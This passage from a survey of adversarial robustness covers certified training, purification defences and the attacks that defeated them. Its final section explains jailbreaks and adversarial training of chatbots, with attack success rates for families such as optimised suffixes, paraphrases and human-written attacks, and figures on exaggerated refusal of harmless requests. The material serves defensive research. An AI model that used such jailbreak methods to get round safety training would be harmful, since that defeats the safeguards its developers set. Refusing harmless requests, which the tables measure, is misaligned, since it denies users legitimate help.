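1. Before the ReLU, the first unit is 0.8 for the original input. The attacker can move it by 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, so it lies between 0.5 and 1.1.
2. The second unit is 0.1 and can also move by 0.3, so it lies between −0.2 and 0.4. The ReLU changes this range to 0 to 0.4.
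3. The smallest possible margin is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. It is positive, so the input is certified.

The true minimum is 0.5. The interval calculation gives too low a value because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires a high x₂, with the highest h₂, which requires a low x₂. With a budget of 0.15, it gives 0.35 − 0.55 = −0.2, which fails to prove robustness even though the true minimum is still positive, at 0.35.

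This error grows with depth. Suppose a layer takes two numbers, a and b, each between −1 and 1, and outputs their sum and their difference. Both outputs lie between −2 and 2. A second, identical layer gives 2a and 2b, still between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic treats the sum and the difference as independent and gives −4 to 4. After ten such layers, the interval is 32 times too wide. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) note in *CTBENCH* that the error of IBP grows exponentially with depth in general.

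Training on these bounds favours weights that keep the intervals narrow, which makes the network easier to certify but less accurate. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a network trained this way by Mao and colleagues classified only 48.51% of unaltered pictures correctly. Surprisingly, training on more precise bounds usually gives worse results. The common explanation is that the added precision makes the loss less smooth and harder to minimise.

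### Bounds combined with attacks

The most successful methods now mix an upper bound with an attack, whose errors go in opposite directions:

- SABR runs PGD first, then computes intervals only for a small box around the altered picture that PGD found.
- TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest.
- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses, (1 − α) · attack loss + α · interval loss.
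- AD-CERT, by Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replaces the attack loss in this average. The network learns to give attacked pictures the same class probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" network gives the originals.

None of these mixed losses is a true upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss no longer proves that the network is robust. A separate program, called a verifier, supplies the proof after training. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines tighter bounds with a method that splits the problem into cases.

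In the example with a budget of 0.15, a verifier can treat the second unit's active and inactive cases separately. If the unit is active, the margin is (2x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ − 2x₂) = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.4. If it is inactive, the margin is 2x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.35. The margin is positive in both cases, so the input is safe after all. Each further split can double the number of cases, which is why current verifiers fail on large networks.

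Melis and colleagues compared each AD-CERT network with its teacher, which had the same seven-layer design. The table gives percentages for ℓ∞ attacks. The MNIST budget of 0.3 is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset and budget | Teacher: clean | Teacher: AutoAttack | AD-CERT: clean | AD-CERT: AutoAttack | AD-CERT: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43 | 93.83 | 98.85 | 94.64 | 93.98 |
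| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 | 72.41 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55 | 41.99 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 | 33.16 | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 |

The teachers' certified accuracy was about zero. The verifier could not prove robustness on any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds per picture, but the teachers may still be robust on many of them. The true robust accuracy of the AD-CERT networks is known quite precisely, because it lies between their certified accuracy and their accuracy under attack, which are within about 3.3 points of each other.

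At a perturbation size of 8/255, the CIFAR-10 record under AutoAttack is 75.28%, more than twice AD-CERT's certified accuracy. Most of this difference comes from the larger networks and extra training images used to set the record, since AD-CERT's small teacher network reached only 41.99% under attack. In a network of this size, certification lowers robust accuracy by about six points and clean accuracy by about 20.

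Progress at this budget has also been slow. Plain IBP, which dates from 2018, reaches 35.28% certified accuracy when Mao and colleagues tune it well, half a percentage point less than AD-CERT. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, likewise found that progress at larger budgets has stalled. They also warn that researchers commonly tune methods on the test set, and they got consistently worse results on CIFAR-10 when they tuned on held-out images instead.

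### Which guarantees exist

For small convolutional networks, the guarantees are strong on MNIST and moderate on CIFAR-10 at small perturbation budgets. The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 in these sources is 66.04%, for a seven-layer network that Ladner and colleagues include in the 2026 competition. That network classifies 83.54% of unaltered pictures correctly. A wider version has higher clean accuracy but only 60.28% certified accuracy, partly because the verifier timed out on 14.33% of the test pictures. Better verifiers could therefore raise certified accuracy without changing the network.

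At 8/255, the highest figure is 40.39%, for SortNet, which is designed to limit how fast its outputs can change. Networks of this kind have a known Lipschitz constant, K. If the correct class leads by a margin of 0.6 and K is 1, no change to the input smaller than 0.6 can alter the answer. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid K for any network, but it is often so large that the guarantee is useless. With the same margin and a K of 20, the guaranteed distance is only 0.03.

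Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid this in *LipNeXt* by using weight matrices that preserve Euclidean length, so K stays at 1 however many layers the network has. They trained networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet and raised certified accuracy by up to 8 points over earlier Lipschitz networks at an ℓ2 budget of 1. That budget is small for a large photograph, since spreading it evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel image changes each colour value by about two thirds of a brightness level. Randomised smoothing also works with large networks, but its guarantees are only probabilistic.

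A certificate covers one input and one set of changes. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that if the network's answer is wrong, the certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong under those changes. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, but it is measured on a test set, so each new picture still needs its own check when the network is in use.

The proof also depends on the verifier having no bugs, and rounding errors can change the result for inputs very close to the decision boundary. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such failures. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one and solved 3,164 problems.

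## Are there better methods than adversarial training?

Certified training gives provable robustness but greatly reduces accuracy, and no adversarially trained network seems to have raised the CIFAR-10 record since 2024. A better method might start from the cause of the problem. Goodfellow and colleagues explained how small changes across an input add up, but not why trained networks depend on patterns that people can't see. Later explanations address that question, and each suggests an alternative to adversarial training.

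### Useful patterns that an attacker can reverse

Ordinary training rewards any pattern that helps predict the label, visible or not. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that adversarial examples follow from this. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst allowed change:

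useful: E [ y · f(x) ] > 0

robust: E [ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second, like the weak features in the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues. To find out whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which little else could help:

1. Take a training picture, say of a dog, and choose another class, say cat.
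2. Alter the picture slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Store it with the label "cat". To a person it looks like a mislabelled dog.
4. Train a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way, and test it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

With new classes chosen at random, the network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data. Faint visible features of the new class in the altered pictures could explain part of this accuracy. A second version rules out that explanation by giving each class a fixed new label, so that, for example, every dog picture is labelled as a cat. A network that learned from visible shapes would then call real dogs cats. The network still classified 43.7% of the test pictures correctly, over four times the 10% expected from guessing.

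The altered patterns must therefore carry real information about the classes. They also help explain why one adversarial example often fools several networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled pictures, and those that learned most were also the ones most often fooled by the original network's adversarial examples.

Non-robust features can't be the only cause of adversarial examples, though. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't use these features. A new network trained on his examples learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether patterns extracted from networks trained on labels should count as useful features.

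If the training data partly cause a network's weakness to attacks, one remedy is to change the data. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt each training picture to keep only the features an adversarially trained network responds to. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures, without any attacks, produced a fairly robust network. This shows that the weakness lies partly in the data, but it doesn't replace adversarial training, because rebuilding the pictures requires a network that was trained that way.

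### Too many features in too few dimensions

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) attribute adversarial examples to superposition, which is when a network layer represents more features than it has units. A layer with 20 units can hold only 20 features at right angles to one another, but it can hold many more if they overlap a little. This works well as long as few of them are active at once.

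Features that overlap can interfere with each other. Suppose one feature overlaps with 80 others by 0.1 each, and the network filters out any signal below 0.2. An ordinary picture that activates three of the others at a strength of 0.5 adds 3 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, which is filtered out. An attacker who activates all 80 at a strength of 0.05 adds 80 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.4, and the network responds as if the feature were present. Small contributions add up inside the layer as they do in a linear classifier, and an attacker can exploit this at every layer.

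Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 artificial features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer led the networks to pack in more of them, and the networks generally became more vulnerable. But vulnerability dropped when features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced the packing, so the effect runs in both directions in these small networks.

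In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, they could test whether robustness affects superposition but not the reverse, because nobody knows how to adjust superposition directly in a real network. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. The autoencoders reconstructed activity better in more robust ResNets, which suggests less superposition. The account by Ilyas and colleagues also predicts this result. If adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, it has fewer features to pack, so the reduced overlap would be a consequence of robustness. Separating the two accounts would take a method that reduces overlap without using attacks, which would also be a new defence.

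### The images a network is sure about

A third explanation concerns the whole space of possible images. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 90%. To sample from it, they start with random noise and change the pixels step by step, within the allowed range of values, to raise the class's probability until it passes 90%.

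They then measured how many dimensions the samples spread over, mainly with the participation ratio:

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one principal direction. Three equal variances give a dimension of 3. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 144/102, or about 1.4, because most of the spread lies along one direction.

For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the set of images classified with high confidence as one class had about 3,060 dimensions out of 3,072. Natural photographs of one class had about 10. CLIP gave a similar result on larger images, with more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions for "a photo of a bedroom" and about as many for a string of random letters. If the images that a network classifies with high confidence as "cat" extend in almost every direction, then any picture of a dog is probably close to one of them.

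A simplified model makes this more precise. If the set is a randomly placed ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D, a random image lies at an average squared distance of about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. With D = 3,072 and a fairly wide ellipsoid, this is about 510 for d = 10. In simulations it fell to about 50 when the ellipsoid filled all the dimensions.

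Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, from an undefended one to the large network of Bartoldson and colleagues. Networks with higher robust accuracy had perceptual manifolds that were lower in dimension and further from random images. The manifolds of the most robust networks still had a dimension of about 250, roughly 25 times that of natural images. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the lowest dimensions were 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses. People could recognise samples from these classes, but samples from nearly all the others looked like noise.

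This correlation doesn't show that lowering the dimension would make a network robust. Adversarial training could produce both effects separately, and none of the 18 networks had been through training aimed at the dimension itself. The measurements are also linked in ways that have little to do with geometry:

- Each sample starts as random noise, which already spreads over all 3,072 dimensions. If a tiny change is enough to make a network confident, its samples remain almost pure noise and the dimension comes out high. The dimension may then partly restate how easily small changes sway the network.
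- Robust networks are less confident. They typically give 60 to 70% to the correct class of a test picture, while undefended networks often give 95% or more. A threshold of 90% is therefore much stricter for the robust ones. Dividing all of a network's class scores by two would leave every answer unchanged, and so its robust accuracy, but would shrink the set of images above the threshold.

The simplified model also gives distances much larger than those in real attacks. At d = 250 it gives a squared distance of about 470, or a distance of 22, but the full ℓ∞ change of 8/255 has a length of only 1.74. If the model were right, the best networks should be almost impossible to fool. A convincing test would penalise the dimension during training, without adversarial examples, and then attack the trained network. Salvatore and colleagues claim only that a lower dimension is probably necessary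 for robustness, not that it is sufficient.

### Averaging over random noise

None of these explanations has yet produced a practical defence, and the main alternatives to adversarial training came from other work. The oldest still in use is randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of a picture, each with different Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen and co-workers gave the method a firm theoretical basis in 2019.

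If the network gives this answer on a share p of all noisy copies, with p above one half, no change to the picture shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

in the ℓ2 norm can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.32. With p = 99% it is 0.58.

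The formula can be derived from the case of a flat decision boundary. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the right side, the picture must lie 1.28 standard deviations of the noise inside the boundary, and an attacker has to push it that far before half of the copies cross. Cohen and co-workers proved that no other shape of boundary lets an attacker succeed with a shorter push, so the guarantee holds for any network of any size.

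Prediction takes far more computation than the single pass an ordinary classifier needs. Nobody can compute p exactly, so the defender estimates a lower limit from a sample of noisy copies. If 1,000 copies all get the same answer, p is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, which limits the radius to 0.62 for σ = 0.25. If 100,000 copies all agree, the limit rises to 0.95, so a hundred times as much computation makes the radius about 55% longer.

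The noise also makes pictures harder to recognise. At σ = 0.25, its standard deviation is about 64 brightness levels, and adding more noise increases the certified radius but lowers accuracy. Smoothing is a reasonable choice for small ℓ2 changes. With σ = 0.25, certifying the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5 requires the network to give the same answer on 97.7% of noisy copies. Smoothing is much less suitable for the usual ℓ∞ limit, because certifying every change of up to 8/255 takes an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Even with σ = 0.5, the network would have to give the same answer on 99.975% of very noisy copies.

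### Cleaning the picture before classifying it

Purification leaves the classifier alone and tries to remove the attack. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which does this with an existing diffusion model:

1. Add a moderate amount of noise to the incoming picture, xₐ, to get √α · xₐ + √(1 − α) · ε, where ε is Gaussian noise and α is slightly below 1.
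2. Run the diffusion model from that noise level to remove the noise again.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

If α is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times the largest change an 8/255 attack can make to a pixel. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked pictures closer together. But too much noise would erase the cat, so the amount has to be a compromise.

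In its first tests, on 512 CIFAR-10 images, DiffPure reached 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network with the same architecture and no outside data. DiffPure also did well against kinds of attack that had defeated adversarially trained networks, with 70.9% for ℓ2 changes of length 1 and 55.0% for warps, because neither the diffusion model nor the classifier had trained on any attack. Nie and colleagues noted that purification is too slow for real-time use and that it can't handle colour changes because diffusion models are sensitive to colour.

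### What stronger attacks left of purification

An attacker who knows about the purifier needs the gradient through the whole process, including dozens of denoising steps. Computing it in the usual way requires more memory than most machines have. Nie and colleagues used an approximation called the adjoint method. Others used BPDA, which runs the purifier forwards but computes the gradient as if the purifier left the picture unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that BPDA fails here because a diffusion purifier substantially changes even clean pictures.

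Purifiers are also random, so an attack that works once may fail the next time. Attackers respond by averaging the gradient over several runs, usually 20. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) combined this averaging with gradients from a shortened version of the denoising process, which reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84%. They also found that AutoAttack is the wrong test for such defences, since it left DiffPure with 63.60% accuracy, almost 17 points more than plain PGD did.

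*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) then computed exact gradients. Its attack stores only the picture between one denoising step and the next, and recomputes everything else when needed. This keeps memory use constant and roughly doubles the time. *ADBM* (2024) had already used exact gradients against DiffPure and judged earlier tests insufficient, but Du and colleagues applied them to several purifiers and controlled the randomness more carefully. When each picture went through the purifier once, three repetitions of an attack on the same 60 pictures had left between 48% and 58% accuracy, so they averaged the classifier's output over 50 purified copies.

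| Purifier (CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255) | Earlier test | Robust accuracy | Stronger test | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | AutoAttack, adjoint method | 70.64% | Du and colleagues | 42.75% |
| Discrete diffusion model | BPDA | 76.47% | Du and colleagues | 35.48% |
| Energy-based model | BPDA | 49.80% | Du and colleagues | 6.08% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.59% | Lee and Kim | 24.06% |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.91% | Lee and Kim | 33.48% |

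Purification held up better against ℓ2 changes of length 0.5. Nie and colleagues reported 78.58% for DiffPure, and Du and colleagues later measured 77.65% with 50 copies but only 70.00% with one. An adversarially trained network of the same design scored 78.32% in Nie and colleagues' comparison, so purification roughly matched it without training on any attack.

Despite its name, purification may not work by removing the attacker's changes. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) considers an attacker who also knows which random numbers the purifier will draw. The purifiers could not remove this attacker's changes, which implies that much of their usual robustness comes from unpredictability. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* likewise finds that purification seldom restores the original picture and mostly smooths the changes.

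The claim about unforeseen attacks has also weakened. *TARO* (2026) tested a variant of DiffPure against DiffBreak, an attack that makes gradual changes across the whole picture and uses the perceptual distance LPIPS instead of an ℓp limit. The variant's accuracy fell to 0.0%, while *TARO*'s own purifier did substantially better. A purifier's protection also depends on its training data. In Du and colleagues' tests, a purifier trained on food photographs protected only 7.65% of CIFAR-10 pictures, while one trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet protected 37.89%.

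### Training the purifier on attacks

If purifiers fail because they have never met an attack, adversarial training could help them too. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, keep the classifier fixed and train the purifier. For each attacked picture, the method adds noise, blanks out random patches and lets a generative network fill them in. It repeats this with four masks that together cover the whole picture, so that every pixel in the final version comes from the generator. The generator's loss has two parts:

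loss = ordinary reconstruction loss + 0.1 · classification loss on the purified picture

The second part penalises the generator when the classifier gets its output wrong. For one existing purifier, this raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.57% to 72.85%, and with a larger classifier it reached 76.37%.

The larger figure is above the 75.28% record on RobustBench, but the evidence is too weak to treat it as a new record. Lin and colleagues tested on only 512 images, which gives a margin of error of nearly four points either way. More importantly, their method is random and they relied on AutoAttack, which overestimated DiffPure's robustness by 17 points in Lee and Kim's tests. The improvement over the same purifier without adversarial training is more believable than either absolute figure, though a weak attack could inflate that too. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based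 Purification* proposes a similar hybrid that trains the diffusion model itself on adversarial changes.

### Asking for robustness to most changes

Another proposal changes the goal. *PRBench* measures probabilistic robustness, the chance that a network still gives the right answer after a random change:

PR(x) = probability, over random δ within the limit, that f(x + δ) = y

Supporters of probabilistic robustness argue that many applications only need the risk of failure to be small. Training for this goal can be as simple as adding random noise to each picture. CVaR, a more elaborate method, samples many random changes to each picture and trains mainly on those with the highest losses. AT-PR, a hybrid with adversarial training, runs several PGD attacks and trains on the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of other adversarial examples.

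The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with random changes of up to 0.03, or about 8/255. *PRBench* measures probabilistic robustness only on pictures that the network already classifies correctly. The fourth column is this figure multiplied by clean accuracy, so that pictures the network misclassifies from the start count as failures.

| Training | Clean | Random changes, correct pictures only | Random changes, all pictures | AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
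|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 92.6% | 0.0% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 93.3% | 0.0% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 98.67% | 88.7% | 0.0% | 61 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 99.68% | 86.1% | 44.01% | 160 |
| PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 83.5% | 46.34% | 30 |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 99.55% | 83.0% | 48.99% | 25 |

*PRBench* concludes that adversarial training provides probabilistic robustness "for free" and that separate methods may hardly be necessary. That follows from the third column, but in the fourth, an undefended network beats PGD training by nine points, because adversarial training misclassifies so many pictures before any noise is added. Adversarial training catches up only when the changes are larger. At a limit of 0.12, PGD training gets about 79.5% of all pictures right and uniform noise training 66.4%, but Gaussian noise training reaches 79.6%. For someone who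 cares only about random changes, noise training takes less compute and is generally at least as good.

However, random changes are much less likely to fool a classifier than deliberately chosen ones. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 100 weights, random changes flip the label only about three times in ten million, but an attacker with the same budget flips it every time. The classifier's probabilistic robustness is still 99.99997%. Probabilistic robustness therefore doesn't measure resistance to deliberate attacks, even by attackers who can't see inside the network. It suits sensor noise and transmission errors if the chosen distribution resembles the real one.

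### All methods at the same attack limit

The next table compares methods on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. AutoAttack suits networks that use no randomness, while testing purifiers requires exact gradients averaged over many runs. Randomised smoothing has no entry because its guarantee is for ℓ2 changes.

| Method | Clean | Robust | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained vision transformer, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% | AutoAttack |
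| Diffusion purification (DiffPure), 2026 test | 93.33% | 42.75% | Exact gradients, 510 pictures |
| Energy-based purification, 2026 test | 85.69% | 6.08% | Exact gradients, 510 pictures |
| AToP, 2024 | 91.99% | 76.37% | AutoAttack on a random defence, 512 pictures |
| Training on uniform noise, 2025 | 94.17% | 0.0% | AutoAttack |
| Certified training (AD-CERT), 2026 | 53.69% | 35.84% | Proof |

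The networks have very different sizes, so comparisons within one architecture are fairer. With a WideResNet-28-10, robust accuracy is 42.75% for purification and 65.24% for adversarial training without outside data. On ImageNet at 4/255, Du and colleagues measured 22% for a purified ResNet-50, while Nie and colleagues reported 37.89% for an adversarially trained one. With a WideResNet-50-2, purification reaches 34% and adversarial training 39.25%, but Du and colleagues used only 100 ImageNet pictures, so this gap is too small to show which method is better.

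The network that reached 65.24% also used a generative model, but only to produce extra training pictures. At this attack limit, generative models have so far improved robustness more when used in training than as filters at prediction time, and using them in training adds no computation to each prediction. The two uses can also be combined. Nie and colleagues passed purified pictures to an adversarially trained classifier and measured higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack than with an ordinary classifier. Because that test used the adjoint method, the size of the benefit will remain uncertain until someone attacks the combination with exact gradients.

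## Does adversarial training of language models generalise any better?

Researchers can compare defences for image models because they share a standard limit on how much an attack may change each pixel, such as 8/255. Text has no equivalent limit, because it consists of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed list, which can't be altered by an arbitrarily small amount, and because no norm measures whether two sentences mean the same thing. Counting the changed words doesn't work either, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

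The failure to prevent is often different too. A chatbot's developer mainly wants to stop the model from giving harmful answers, whatever the prompt. Researchers call a prompt that gets such an answer out of a safety-trained model a jailbreak. In 2025, Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argued that this shift has made the problem harder in three ways:

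- It is harder to define. Any text at all may count as an attack, and whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement.
- It is harder to solve. Gradients are less useful for choosing among discrete tokens, and people still find worse inputs than automated attacks do. Training on automated attacks therefore misses some of the strongest ones.
- It is harder to evaluate. Most papers use another language model to judge the answers. The judge makes mistakes, an attack can fool it, and a defence that filters answers with a similar judge will score well by construction.

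Rando and colleagues also mention an opposing view that jailbreaks may be the simpler problem because the model only has to avoid one kind of behaviour. An image classifier under attack must still find the right class, whereas a chatbot can refuse. But a model that refuses everything is useless, so robustness tests must also measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

### A spam filter and nine alterations

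Spam filtering is a simpler case, because the labels are fixed and the tester can list the alterations. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, trained BERT, a fairly small language model, to separate spam from legitimate text messages. They then retrained it with the same settings on messages with two kinds of alteration, inserted letters and invisible characters, so only the data differed. They tested it on seven other kinds. The table shows how much altered spam each version caught.

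| Alteration left out of the limited training | No adversarial training | Trained on two kinds | Trained on all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added space | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Deleted letter | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Swapped letters | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Letter replaced by a digit or symbol | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Replaced word | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Reordered characters | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |
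| Look-alike characters | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

Salman and colleagues place the first five alterations in the same family as inserted letters. On these five, the limited training came within 2.3 points of full training. On the last two, which work at the level of character encoding, the gaps were 4.0 and 19.8 points. The researchers conclude that robustness carries over within a family of alterations but not reliably to a different family.

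The contrast is partly because the filter already caught at least 94% of the first five kinds before any adversarial training, which left little to gain. On look-alike characters, the limited training achieved about two thirds of the gain from full training (38.4 of 58.2 points), and the share was the same for reordered characters. Some robustness therefore transferred between families, but one in five messages with look-alike characters still got through. Full training also raised the share of legitimate messages marked as spam from 0.30% to 0.82%.

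### The objective for a chatbot

Training a chatbot to refuse takes a harmful request x, a refusal, and an example of the harmful answer to avoid. The usual objective has three terms:

min over θ of E [ −log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful answer | x + δ) ] + E [ −log p(good answer | ordinary request) ]

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to an answer, and δ is the allowed change that makes the harmful answer most likely. The first term raises the probability of the refusal under attack, and the second lowers the probability of the harmful answer. The third trains the model on normal conversations to keep it useful. Without this term, models can learn to refuse every prompt.

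The second term of the loss has no lower limit. Reducing the harmful answer's probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers the loss by 4.6, as much as raising the refusal's probability from 1% to 100%. Training could therefore keep reducing the probability of an already rare answer at the expense of everything else. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by almost switching off the first two terms once they fall below set values.

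Some methods replace the third term with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities on ordinary requests have moved from the original model's. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) generally got better results with this penalty than with extra training on normal conversations.

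### Changing the text, the embeddings or the activations

The main training schemes differ in what δ may change. R2D2, which Mazeika and co-workers introduced in 2024, searches for actual text to add to the request. Each candidate requires its own pass through the model, so finding one adversarial text takes about 2,570 passes.

Xhonneux and colleagues instead perturb the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. These numbers vary continuously, so gradient steps work as they do on images. Their method, CAT, takes ten steps per request and limits each embedding's change to roughly 5–10% of the average embedding length. This requires 20 passes, and they estimate that the whole training run takes 299 times less computation than R2D2.

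A perturbed embedding usually matches no real token, so nobody could type the inputs that CAT trains on. CAT still made all five models tested more robust on average to attacks made of real text. The perturbations seem to be responsible, because a related method did not improve robustness when Xhonneux and colleagues left them out. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies this transfer mathematically in a simplified transformer.

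The related method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It measures how far training has shifted the model towards refusal:

h = log [ p(refusal | x + δ) / p₀(refusal | x) ] − log [ p(harmful answer | x + δ) / p₀(harmful answer | x) ]

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

where p₀ is the original model's probability. With β = 0.1, the target for h is 5, so training aims to make refusal about 150 times as likely, relative to the harmful answer, as it was originally. Going past the target raises the loss again, which limits how far the model drifts. In their experiments, a smaller β gave more robustness and less usefulness, as the formula suggests.

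Latent adversarial training perturbs activations, the numbers passed between the model's layers. Sheshadri and colleagues use gradient steps to find changes at several layers that steer the model towards the harmful answer, then train the model to refuse despite them. They hoped that later layers represent more abstract features, so that one perturbation would cover many differently worded attacks. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) replaces this search with a fixed change to the internal feature associated with refusal, and found this change to be close to the worst case.

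Six attacks on the open model Llama-3-8B had an average success rate of 19.6% before further training. Refusal training without perturbations lowered the rate to 6.0%, and training with embedding and latent perturbations lowered it to 1.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the refusal examples, though the perturbations cut the remaining success rate by more than two thirds.

Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that embedding and latent training each take nine times as many passes as plain refusal training, and that R2D2 takes 6,558 times as many. But R2D2 used only about 36 times as many GPU hours as their own method, so counting passes overstates the difference in compute.

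### Short attacks in training, longer ones in use

Searching for text also takes longer as the added text grows. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, asked whether training on short additions protects against long ones. They analysed a one-layer linear transformer that solves regression problems from N examples in its prompt. The attacker appends M further examples and may shift each by a limited amount. The robust error of the trained model is at most of order

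d + d²/N + N² · M_test² / M_train⁴

where d is the number of dimensions, and M_train and M_test are the lengths of the attack in training and in use. Only the last term depends on these lengths. If the test attack becomes four times as long, M_test² grows sixteenfold, and doubling the training length cancels this exactly. The training length therefore only needs to grow with the square root of the attack length. The result gives a rate of growth, not a safe length, since the bound leaves out constant factors.

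Experiments on five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters partly support this. For the type of attack used in training, the success rate rose with √M_test / M_train, where M is the number of tokens the attack adds to the prompt, and the correlation was above 0.7 in every model. Training on additions of 20 tokens cut success rates by at least 30% for additions of up to 120 tokens. On Llama-3-8B, this training took 13.1 hours, compared with 20.2 hours for additions of 50 tokens.

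For two other ways of finding the added text, the relationship held in only some models. Training on short additions also helped against an attack that rewrites the whole request, but additions longer than 20 tokens brought no clear further gain. On Vicuna-7B, this attack succeeded on 84% of requests without adversarial training, 42% after training on 20-token additions and 55% after training on 50-token ones. Training on short additions thus saves time within one family of attacks and partly protects against another.

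### Transfer between families of attack

*MixAT* (2025) compares several methods on Zephyr-7B, another open model. Its own method paraphrases a harmful request and then perturbs the paraphrase's embeddings, so the perturbations start from text that is already adversarial. The first four columns of figures give the share of harmful requests on which attacks succeeded. The last column gives how often the model answered harmless requests from XSTest, which tests for exaggerated caution.

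| Trained on | Optimised additions | Paraphrases | Human-written attacks | At least one attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.0% | 87.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Optimised additions (R2D2) | 0.0% | 65.0% | 45.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Paraphrases | 55.0% | 2.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Embeddings (CAT) | 5.0% | 40.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
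| MixAT and optimised additions | 2.5% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

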